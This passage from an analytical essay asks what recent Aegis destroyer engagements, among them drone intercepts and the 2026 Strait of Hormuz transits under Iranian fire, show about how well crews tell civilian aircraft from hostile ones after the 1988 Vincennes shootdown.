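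This is good evidence that Aegis can defend a ship near a hostile coast, which some critics doubted in 1988. It is much weaker evidence about identification, because the number of attacks does not show how often crews mistake harmless aircraft for hostile ones. Calculating that error rate would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft came near the ships while the crews were expecting an attack, and how many of them the crews marked as hostile. The Navy has not published these figures. The drone tests of the 1980s had the same gap because they also counted only attackers.

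Drones also make some decisions easier. Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, describes an Aegis destroyer that shot down a drone heading towards it. Officials were not sure that the ship was its target, but the captain did not need to be sure because nobody was aboard the drone. If it had been harmless to the ship, the mistake would have wasted a missile. A captain has far more reason to wait when unsure about an aircraft with people in it.

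### Back in the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 American forces fought Iran, and Aegis destroyers came under fire in the strait where Vincennes had patrolled. On 4 May USS Truxtun and USS Mason entered the Gulf under attack from boats, missiles and drones. Washington Examiner's *Two US destroyers transit Strait of Hormuz under Iranian missile barrage* (2026) reports that neither ship was damaged and that Apache helicopters and other aircraft covered them. Three days later the two ships and a third destroyer left the Gulf. In a statement of 7 May, US Central Command said its forces had intercepted the Iranian attacks (CENTCOM, 2026).

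These passages resembled 3 July 1988 more closely than the Red Sea fighting did, because the ships faced small boats and air contacts together in a narrow strait. The ships had two advantages over Vincennes: friendly aircraft were already overhead, and the air attack was real, so a crew that assumed an unknown contact was hostile was more likely to be right. The passages are evidence that crews could fight around friendly helicopters. Neither report mentions airliners, so the passages don't show whether crews could also pick out a civilian flight leaving Bandar Abbas.

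Another destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that its ballistic missiles had struck two American destroyers (*Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, Naval Today, 2026). A claim by one side in a war is poor evidence by itself, and this one is about whether Aegis stops missiles, not whether crews recognise aircraft.

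The year's clearest identification error involved two American aircraft and no Aegis ship. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the strait because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) adds that Iran had just launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. As with Gettysburg, the mistake came soon after real attacks, when people were expecting more.
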